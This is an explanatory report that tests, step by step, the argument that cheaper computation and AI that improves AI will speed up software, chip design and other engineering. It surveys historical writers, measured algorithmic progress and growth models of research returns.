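# Whether accelerating computation leads to an explosion in software and machine design that brings other technologies forward

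## What is the claim, and what steps does it rest on?

Since the 1950s, mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers have argued that progress in computing will speed up progress in technology as a whole. The argument starts from a measured trend, the falling price of computation, and ends with a claim about dates: machines, medicines and materials that people expect decades from now will arrive sooner, because computers will do more and more of the work of designing them. Many writers call the far end of this process the technological singularity, a name that covers too much to be of use in testing the argument. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings of it, ranging from accelerating change to progress that becomes infinite at a definite moment, which few people, if any, think plausible. It is easier to take the argument apart into five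 statements:

1. Computation gets cheaper exponentially, which means that its price falls by the same proportion in every equal period.
2. Cheaper computation yields better software and better designs.
3. Better design tools help to make their own successors, so that improvement feeds on itself.
4. The gain spreads from computing to other kinds of engineering.
5. Dates that forecasters set by assuming the old pace are therefore too late.

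Time compression means that progress takes fewer years than it would have at the earlier pace. For example, an engineer might estimate that, at the present pace, a battery holding twice the energy per kilogram is twenty years away. Then computing gets cheaper, and programs that simulate materials improve. Those programs help people write still better ones, which shorten the search for a suitable material, and the battery arrives after eight years.

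### Compute, algorithmic efficiency and recursive self-improvement

Compute is the amount of computation used to train, run or experiment with AI models. Researchers usually count it in arithmetic operations. Suppose training a model takes 10^24 operations. One machine that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 32 years, while a thousand such machines working together would need less than twelve days. When computation gets cheaper, more people can afford a thousand machines.

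Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs less compute to reach a fixed level of AI capability. If a better training method brings a model to the same test score with half the operations, efficiency has doubled. The thousand machines then finish in about six days, with no new chips.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help develop better AI systems, which in turn help develop still better ones. Suppose a model suggests a change that cuts the compute needed for training by a tenth. Its developers use the saved compute to train a better model, which suggests the next change. Progress accelerates if successive savings take twelve months to find, then nine, then seven. The process is still recursive if they take twelve months, then sixteen, then twenty-two, because the easy savings have already been found, but progress slows. Full automation, with no human researchers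 involved, is the extreme case, but partial help also counts.

### Where the steps come from

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. Sandberg quotes a passage from it that later writers took up, in which Ulam recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology". To von Neumann, this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The remark concerns technology as a whole and doesn't explain the acceleration, whether by cheap computation or by machines that design machines.

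Alan Turing hinted at such an explosion in 1951, when he said that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments). The British statistician I. J. Good described how one might happen. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. With a little more money, they would build "the baby Newton". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to then develop explosively, far faster than it ever had, with medicine making giant strides every month.

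Three years later, Good (1965) put the core of this into a short deduction in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good went straight from there to an "intelligence explosion", which he thought would "unquestionably" follow.

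Good's deduction shows that a better machine would be built. It doesn't show that the next improvement would come sooner than the last one or be as large, and on those points Good offers only an adverb. He therefore argued that design tools improve their successors, but only asserted that the gain would spread to the rest of science. He relied very little on cheap hardware. In 1962 he credited recent progress in AI more to programming techniques than to faster computers, and in 1965 he held that the designers would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought. His guess for the date was 1978.

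K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, discussed the spread to other engineering more fully in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book chiefly about machines that build things molecule by molecule. Drexler separated "technical AI", which deals with the physical world, from "social AI", which deals with human minds. A program can be very good at designing pumps or circuits without being able to hold a conversation, so automated engineering could arrive before anything that resembles a person. Foresight, the institute Drexler helped to found, still takes this view. It considers the most useful systems to be those that could design new products thousands of times faster than teams of human engineers, and it does not require them to reproduce the full range of human cognition. Drexler's version assumes less than Good's, because a machine could affect other fields without surpassing humans at every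 intellectual activity.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tied the idea to the price of computation. He observed that computer hardware had improved along an "amazingly steady curve" for decades, and largely on that basis he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biology. The first three depend in large part on better hardware.

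Vinge used an analogy to predict what would follow if superhuman intelligence arrived. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can run "what if" simulations in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would gain a similar advantage over people. Developments that people had thought were "a million years" away would then probably happen in the next century. The analogy makes a large speed-up imaginable, but it provides no way to estimate the size of that speed-up in a field such as battery chemistry, where much of the delay comes from waiting for cells to be tested rather than from the chemist's thinking.

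*The Law of Accelerating Returns*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), did the most to support the first statement with data and to spell out the last. Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. By his reckoning, it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Each technology, such as the vacuum tube or the integrated circuit, follows an S-shaped curve and levels off; a new one then takes over and the overall growth continues. Kurzweil expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

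Kurzweil argues that most forecasters get dates wrong because they take what he calls the "intuitive linear" view, assuming that progress will continue at the pace they have experienced in the last few years. He recalls a Nobel laureate who said that self-replicating nanoengineered machines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that the work would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress, but replied that the rate doubles every decade, so it would take only 25 calendar years.

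A hundred years of progress fit into 25 calendar years if each coming decade runs at double the rate of the one before. Ten years at twice today's rate give 20 years of progress, ten more at four times give 40, and five at eight times give another 40. Over ten decades, the total is about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, which is Kurzweil's best-known number. If the rate instead rises smoothly from today's level, the hundred years of progress take about 30 calendar years. The doubling time makes a bigger difference. If the rate doubles every twenty years, the same progress takes about 43 years. Kurzweil's doubling every decade refers to how quickly one major technical approach replaces another, which is far harder to count than operations per second.

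Kurzweil shows exponential curves for DNA sequencing, communications, data storage and miniaturisation, but these do not establish that cheap computation drives progress in those fields. He himself notes that the growth in magnetic storage came mainly from mechanical and electromagnetic advances.

### Exponential change and an intelligence explosion

Kurzweil's model shows that exponential progress doesn't require self-improving AI. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power, dW/dt = bV, where a and b are constants. Together these give dW/dt = abW. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current level, so both knowledge and computing power grow exponentially. The equations can hold even if human engineers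 do all the inventing and use each generation of computers only as a better design tool.

Kurzweil then assumes that spending on computation also grows exponentially. Knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to spending times computing power, and its growth rate itself rises exponentially. His printed solution grows more slowly, with an exponent proportional to the square of time, but his starting equation does yield the double exponential he describes. The model behind this faster growth still includes only people, money and better tools.

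Sandberg reviews simpler cases, including a standard model of an economy as a set of industries that buy from one another. Output in this model grows exponentially if the industries reinvest all of it, even if technology doesn't change. He also describes how progress could appear to explode without accelerating. If machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low level while human intelligence stays constant, observers who are poor at telling the lower levels apart will notice almost nothing for years, then see the machines pass quickly through the narrow human range. Progress that seems sudden is therefore poor evidence of a feedback loop.

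An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI improving AI. Some economists reserve the term for growth that would reach infinity in finite time, but this report uses the wider meaning. An explosion requires AI to do work that human researchers would otherwise have done, so that the supply of research effort grows as the technology improves. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three loops through which this might happen: AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and, with robots, build more chip factories. The loops have very different delays, since training a new leading model takes about three months, bringing a new chip design into production takes many months, and building a new factory takes years.

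Closing such a loop speeds up progress at first, but Forethought notes that progress may slow again if each round of improvement adds too little to the next. A strong enough loop would make the acceleration self-sustaining, so that AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. The full five-step argument predicts a design explosion, in which this self-sustaining acceleration extends from AI to the design of software and machines in general.

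Forecasters need to handle the two kinds of change differently. Smooth exponential growth already appears in past data, and forecasters can allow for it by plotting the data on a logarithmic scale, where constant exponential growth is a straight line. An intelligence explosion would bend that line upwards, so even a correct extension of the old trend would give dates that are too late. Kurzweil's essay contains both ideas. Most of it extends existing curves, but it also imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, who would begin by making themselves even more intelligent.

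### How each step can fail

Each step in the argument adds doubt to the conclusion. If computation does keep getting cheaper, and each of the four inferences after that has an 80 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain has about a 41 per cent chance of holding. A weaker conclusion needs fewer steps. If design tools get better with cheaper computation but never improve their own successors, there is no explosion, but other engineering can still speed up somewhat, producing a modest time compression.

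Cheaper computation may not produce better software. A faster processor runs a poor simulation of a battery in less time but returns the same wrong answer. Kurzweil called adequate hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability, and hoped to find the missing software by copying the design of the brain. Vinge expected the programming to involve many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. Nobody knew when that would happen. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, so the gap might be a factor of ten billion.

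Software can also improve without becoming any better at improving itself. A program that predicts how ions move through a crystal may do that very well and still be useless for writing the next program. Vinge argued that if people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware performance would begin to level off, and the world would have very powerful computers with no way to improve them further. The argument starts from the falling price of computation, but that price had been falling partly because earlier computers helped to design later ones, so the trend depends partly on automating design.

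The gain may stay inside computing. A battery maker who finds a promising material in an afternoon must still charge and discharge test cells for months to learn how they age. Ageing tests are then the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole process however much the others improve. An editor's note at the end of Good's 1962 essay suggested that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to solve them. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay on a personal blog, gives American productivity growth as 112 per cent between 1950 and 1984 but only 73 per cent between 1985 and 2019, when computers spread through the economy. Productivity measures engineering progress only roughly, and growth might have slowed further without computers, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a strong,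 general spillover from computing into other technologies during those years.

Finally, the old dates can still be right even if all the engineering speeds up. A forecaster who expected the acceleration has already counted it, and making the date earlier would count it twice. Or the original date may have been too optimistic. If the engineer who promised the battery in twenty years overlooked half the work, the job would have taken forty years at the old pace and would take twenty at double the pace.

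## Does faster computation by itself bring better software and machine design?

The second step of the argument requires cheaper computation to bring better programs and designs, and not only faster runs of existing programs.

How much a faster machine helps an old program depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. A program that compares every item in a list with every other item takes about n² steps for n items, so a machine a hundred times faster can handle a list ten times as long in the same time. A program that tries every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2^n steps, so the same faster machine can handle only six or seven more choices. Large gains on such problems require someone to find a better method.

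### The case that software lags behind

In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of programming into two kinds. Essential difficulties lie in working out what a program must do and how its parts fit together. Accidental difficulties come from expressing that plan in a form a machine can run. Faster hardware removes only accidental difficulties. Brooks pointed out that removing all of them would raise productivity tenfold only if they took up more than nine-tenths of all the effort.

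Brooks believed that the essential part of programming already took most of the time, and that even with a workstation ten times faster, programmers would still spend most of their day thinking. If a programmer thinks for seven hours and waits for the machine for one, a tenfold speed-up cuts the wait to six minutes and raises output by about 13 per cent. He therefore predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold gain in software productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He did think that many smaller advances, pursued together, should add up to a tenfold gain. He considered hardware the anomaly, since no other technology had improved a millionfold in price and performance in thirty years.

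The same essay describes how cheap hardware did help indirectly, by leading buyers to use packaged software. In 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. Buyers of $50,000 office machines could not, so they adapted their payroll procedures to the packages on sale. Brooks reckons that a program with a thousand users multiplies its developers' productivity by a thousand, even though it is as hard to write as ever.

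Brooks also doubted that AI would change much, but he was judging the AI of his day, chiefly "expert systems" that applied rules collected from human specialists. His doubts don't apply to language models that write code, but his arithmetic still implies that their effect depends on how much of the thinking they take over.

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, criticized forecasts like Kurzweil's and Drexler's. He called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that software hardly improves as computers get faster. His laptop had needed about an hour to index its files for searching ten years earlier, but his new, much faster one had to run overnight. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks, and the work many programs do grows faster than the amount of data. Software also "breaks before it bends",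 and large programs accumulate old code whose parts don't quite fit together.

The laptop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new machine presumably had many more files to index. Lanier's argument about the cost of maintaining large systems is stronger. He also conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved. Programs now learn both tasks from examples, and such programs have since improved a great deal with more compute.

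### How fast algorithms have improved

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace collected records of progress in Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle), chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, industrial optimisation and machine learning. Where she could, she subtracted the gains from faster hardware. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware.

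Chess programs gained about fifty points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. Hardware probably accounted for about half of the gain, though the estimates were noisy. In satisfiability competitions, which compare programs on fixed hardware, performance rose by 5 to 15 per cent a year. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a common way of planning production and schedules, roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware.

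These results contradict Lanier's broad complaint more than Brooks's forecast, which concerned the effort of building software rather than the speed of the finished program. They also probably overstate progress. Grace warned that people tend to report on the algorithms that improve fastest, and that algorithms improve more on easily measured tasks than on the qualities users care about.

Her figures don't show why algorithms and hardware should improve at similar rates. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of which need too much computing power to explore on existing machines. Better hardware then lets researchers try more of them, and some turn out to work. If so, when gains in single-processor speed slowed, algorithms that run on many processors in parallel should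 have kept improving at their old pace, while algorithms that must run one step after another should have fallen behind.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) reduces the problem of selection with a wider survey, covering 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. It identifies 113 families of algorithms, each consisting of methods for the same problem. Around half the families had improved little or not at all, but 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, usually because somebody replaced an exponential-time method with one whose running time grows far more slowly. One such problem is arranging a search tree so that look-ups take the fewest steps. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth cut this to time proportional to n³ for a tree of n items, and in the same year two other researchers cut it almost to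 n, a gain that no processor could have matched on a large tree.

The comparison with hardware depends heavily on the size of the problem:

| Items in the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

For the median algorithm family, gains from better algorithms exceed gains from hardware only when problems reach about a trillion items. Faster machines therefore make existing algorithms more valuable by letting people attempt problems large enough for a better method to matter.

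The survey gives less support to the idea that faster computers lead to these discoveries. During the 1970s, researchers improved 34 per cent of the algorithm families then known. That rate fell in later decades, while computers became much faster. One reason may be that there was little left to find. *Algorithm Improvement*, a keynote talk on this research, reported that nearly two-thirds of the problems had reached their mathematical limit, meaning that no exact method can do better on large inputs by more than a constant factor. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) compiled such limits for the same families and found that a few problems still had large gaps between the best known algorithm and the limit. Sherry and Thompson also suggest that researchers may have moved to approximate methods, which their survey left out.

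### Algorithmic efficiency in AI

Modern AI is one of the approximate methods. In an early measurement of its algorithmic progress, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. They thought that in heavily funded areas of AI, better algorithms were having an effect similar in size to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip.

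The standard estimate for language models is faster. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, so algorithmic efficiency rose almost threefold a year. Their 95 per cent interval is five to fourteen months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Even so, growth in compute contributed more to the improvement in performance than algorithms did.

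Later estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list two estimates for the whole process of building a model, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. In a narrower example they give, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They warn that nobody outside the AI companies has a good idea of how much compute has gone into models since 2024.

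Reducing the compute needed for an existing ability is also different from gaining a new one. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation, note that algorithms may improve faster at reducing the compute that existing capabilities need than at extending what AI can do. They still find it useful to combine both in one number. The difference matters for the five-step argument because a better battery may require an ability that no model yet has, however much compute it uses.

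### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asked which inventions had produced the roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same score. Most changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate effects. Including published estimates for three other improvements (in data, in how text is split into pieces, and in using only part of a network at a time) brought the total to about 76, which is still almost 300 times smaller than the gain Ho and colleagues estimated.

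Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by comparing how different designs improve with size. Before 2017 the usual language model was an LSTM, a network that reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer, which replaced it, handles the pieces of a passage in parallel. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

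The measured saving from a new design can grow with compute even if nobody invents anything further. Suppose the avoidable error falls with compute C in proportion to C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, with b larger than a. To match the old design at compute C, the new one needs compute proportional to C^(a/b). The saving, old compute divided by new, is then proportional to C^(1−a/b). If a/b is two-thirds, a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by ten.

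The second large change was in how researchers divided compute between a bigger network and more training text. At first they followed a 2020 rule that recommended too little text. A corrected rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, came out in 2022. The two rules give similar results for small models but diverge for large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the change from LSTMs to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the corrected rule 3.7-fold, and the improvements that work equally well at every size 2.6-fold. Together they multiply efficiency by about 3,360. That is nearly twelve doublings, more than ten of which come from the two changes whose benefit grows with compute. At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only about twentyfold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would deliver over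 ten years.

The extrapolation extends far beyond the experiments, whose largest network had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and a small error in the LSTM's exponent changes the result a great deal at 2023 budgets. Engineers have also spent far more effort on making Transformers scale well than on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. A factor of 6.5 between the reconstruction and the older estimate remains unexplained. The qualitative finding is better supported, because the gap between the two designs already widened within the range of the experiments.

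Growth in compute is thus a partial cause of progress in AI software. It makes some existing designs more useful, and it probably also helps people recognise good designs, because an idea that works well only in large models looks unremarkable in a small test. The 2020 rule was wrong partly because it was based on small models. But more compute did not produce the Transformer, and spending a bigger budget on LSTMs would have brought much less progress.

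### If compute stopped growing

The compute budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. If savings rise with the cube root of compute, as in the example above, that growth alone raises measured efficiency by about 60 per cent a year. Gundlach and colleagues get a similar figure, about 63 per cent a year, when they compare recent Transformers with LSTMs. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, with no yearly progress. A forecaster who extended the 63 per cent figure as a measure of better algorithms would be counting the growth of compute twice.

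If budgets were frozen, the 60 per cent would drop to zero at once. Developers would keep the gains they had already made and could still add improvements that work at every size, including better data. They would find it harder to discover designs whose benefits appear only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on energy, chip supply or regulation could slow algorithmic progress substantially. The discussion of bottlenecks covers how far a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back research by AI itself.

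Their figures cover only training before 2024 and one kind of efficiency. They leave out reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before answering. An estimate they cite is that this change helps about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, though the models cost much more to run. Gains from such methods may depend on compute more or less strongly than earlier gains did.

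### Chip design as a long test

Chip design is the longest-running test of whether computers help people design better machines. Early designers drew circuits by hand. Over the following decades, programs took over simulating circuits before they were built, placing components, routing the wires between them, and translating a description of what a chip should do into a circuit. Nobody could draw a modern processor with billions of transistors by hand, so people have largely met Vinge's condition for continued hardware progress, which was to automate chip design.

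Chip design is also unusually easy to automate. Brooks warned against expecting programmers to gain from computer graphics as chip designers had, because a drawing captures most of what matters about a flat, layered chip, while software has no natural visual form. The same tools will therefore probably help less with design in general than they have with chips.

Even in semiconductors, better tools did not reduce the human effort needed for progress. Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), found that doubling transistor density takes many times more researchers than it did in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues draw on that work to describe a general pattern, from agriculture to semiconductors, in which raising a technology's level by one per cent increases the flow of further improvements by well under one per cent, so steady growth needs ever more research.

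Over those decades, researchers got far better computers, but each doubling of density also became far harder. The number of researchers reflects only the net effect of these changes. Without design software, it would surely have risen even faster, or the doublings would have stopped. Density also depends on optics, chemistry and factory equipment, where a better layout program helps little. Still, the industry had to hire more people to keep the same pace despite half a century of cheap computation, which is evidence against the view that cheap computation speeds up hardware by itself. The later discussion of self-sustaining acceleration quantifies this relation, the returns to research.

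Engineers have since begun using AI for chip layout. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a system later named AlphaChip could arrange the large blocks of a chip within hours, as well as or better than human engineers. It learns by trial and error, placing one block after another and receiving a score based on estimates such as total wire length. Google has used it to help design its own AI processors.

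Chip-design researchers outside the company disputed the claim. A group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that older optimisation techniques and a commercial tool often did as well or better. Google's team replied that the group had not pre-trained the system on earlier chips and had used far less compute than the original work. Google's use of the layouts shows that the system is good enough for real products, but not that it beats the best conventional tools with the same time and computing power. Even if it did clearly beat them, it would shorten only one stage of the work. Engineers would still have to decide what the chip should do, check the design and wait for a factory to make it.

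## When would AI that improves AI keep accelerating?

The chip industry kept up its pace of improvement by hiring ever more people. If AI systems did the research, each gain in efficiency would also enlarge the research staff, because the same computers could run more AI researchers. Progress would then speed up only if the staff grew faster than the work got harder.

### The growth model

Economists usually describe this race with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L research labour. Efficiency then improves at the rate

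dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers increases the number of improvements. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the number of improvements. With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of researchers produces only about 52 per cent more improvements, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

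Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of efficiency, L^λ / A^β. With a fixed team of human researchers, the numerator stays the same while the denominator grows, so this rate falls. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the rate by 29 per cent.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When efficiency doubles, those computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so labour is proportional to A. This assumes that a method that reduces the compute needed to train models also reduces the compute needed to run them. With L equal to A in suitable units, the growth rate becomes A^λ / A^β, or A^(λ−β). It rises as A grows if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

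The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, provided that effort grows steadily. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and λ is 0.6. Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, then take very different times depending on β:

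| β | r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 4 months | 2.1 months | 30 months |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 4 months | 10.2 months | 67 months |

An r above 1 does not necessarily mean a sudden jump. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes only 7 per cent less time than the last, so the pace doubles only after ten doublings. After a year, efficiency has doubled a little over three times, compared with exactly three at a constant pace. That difference is too small to detect with measurements as uncertain as the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

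Taken literally, the same equation has efficiency reaching infinity after about 60 months, because the doubling times shrink towards zero and add up to a finite total. With a larger r, this happens much sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives the example of a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month and needs two papers to double its efficiency. If each later doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the total never exceeds 8 months. If each takes three times as many papers, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

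Progress can be fast at first even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson also consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about thirtyfold in about ten months. They think this is perhaps similar to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which also comes from better chips and more spending.

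### Estimates of r

Historical data can give an estimate of r before AI does any of the research. If both research effort and efficiency have grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. The difficulty lies in measuring effort. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, made such estimates for several fields. For image recognition, where they counted the researchers in the field, their central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4 between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Eth and Davidson report this and four other central estimates, and add a rough one of their own for algorithms in general:

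| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning and scheduling) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using training data) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is weak. It comes from dividing 28 per cent, the yearly improvement in Sherry and Thompson's median algorithm family, by about 7 per cent, the yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. But most programmers don't look for better algorithms. The 28 per cent also applies only to problems with a billion items. For problems with a thousand items, the same division gives an r of about 0.9.

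Davidson earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computer hardware, or 5 for recent AI chips, though he and Eth think these figures may be somewhat too high. Even if r is 7, β is positive, so the progress of a team of fixed size would slow down, which fits what Bloom and colleagues found for chips.

Eth and Davidson make two upward adjustments to these figures to estimate r for modern AI, and each might double the estimate. One accounts for methods applied after the main training run, such as better prompting and the software that lets a model use tools. The other accounts for new abilities, which a measure of compute savings largely misses. The resulting range is about 1 to 4. They then reduce it to about 0.5 to 2, because every estimate comes from a period when researchers had more computing power each year, and an explosion driven by software alone would not have that growth.

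The work of Gundlach and colleagues, published later that year, supports this reduction. If growth in compute alone raises measured efficiency by 60 per cent a year, it accounts for more than two-fifths of a threefold yearly gain, measured in doublings. Without that part, an r of 1.4 drops to about 0.8. The calculation mixes different kinds of AI, so it only illustrates the size of the problem, but the drop is large enough to move the central estimate for image recognition from acceleration to a fizzle. The upward adjustments also rest on judgement, and without them little in the data puts r clearly above 1.

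### How much progress might fit into a year

Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned such estimates into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They give about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance for more than ten years. The chances of the same amounts of progress fitting into four months are about 40 and 10 per cent. The forecast applies only once an AI company has fully automated its research, and it assumes that the company's compute then stays constant and that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks.

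In one scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each system thinks 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold, but software progress speeds up much less at first, by an estimated 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. This range is based partly on a survey in which five AI researchers estimated that overall AI progress would speed up by 2 to 20 times.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, r sets the pace of progress after the initial speed-up. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The model counts compute for experiments as a research input alongside labour. Only labour grows as AI improves, so if labour has a weight of α and experiments have a weight of 1 − α, r becomes λα/β. In the worked example above, an α of one half would cut r from 1.2 to 0.6, and the ten doublings would take about 81 months instead of 30. The model also lowers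 r after every doubling, until r reaches zero when efficiency hits an assumed limit of between one million and 10 quadrillion times its starting level.

They estimate a 60 per cent chance that progress keeps accelerating after the initial speed-up. This estimate follows almost directly from the range they chose for r. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, and 58 per cent of that scale lies above 1.

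The forecast of three years of progress depends less on r than the forecast of ten years does. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently contributed half of AI progress and compute the other half, so software alone must make six years' worth of progress at its old pace to match three years of total progress. At eight times the old pace, with no further acceleration, that takes nine months. Matching ten years of total progress would take two and a half years. To do that in one year, progress must keep accelerating, or the initial speed-up must be greater than twentyfold. Someone who doubts that r exceeds 1 can therefore still accept the three-year forecast, but has much less reason to accept the ten-year one.

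Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its specific numbers. They are most uncertain about the distance to the limit, which they set partly by guesswork. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a major new approach to AI, or efficiency gains far beyond their range.

### Delays, limits and several laboratories

In the simple model, a better AI system starts contributing to research at once. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the delay before a gain in capability returns as a better research tool. Mikhail Burtsev, a researcher at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, borrows an idea from the study of epidemics, the reproduction number:

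R = χa / σ

Here, a is how much a small gain in capability could raise later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that effect that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Each small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, while the effect of each gain dies away if R is below 1. When capability is the logarithm of efficiency and AI supplies all the labour, as in the Jones model, σ equals β, the combined gain χa equals λ, and R equals r.

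In this model, extra money or human researchers can speed up progress without changing R, because they speed up the feedback and the growing difficulty equally. But because of the delay, an extra gain can multiply by at most R in each delay period, however much research a company does. With an R of 1.2 and a delay of six months, the gain grows by at most 44 per cent a year.

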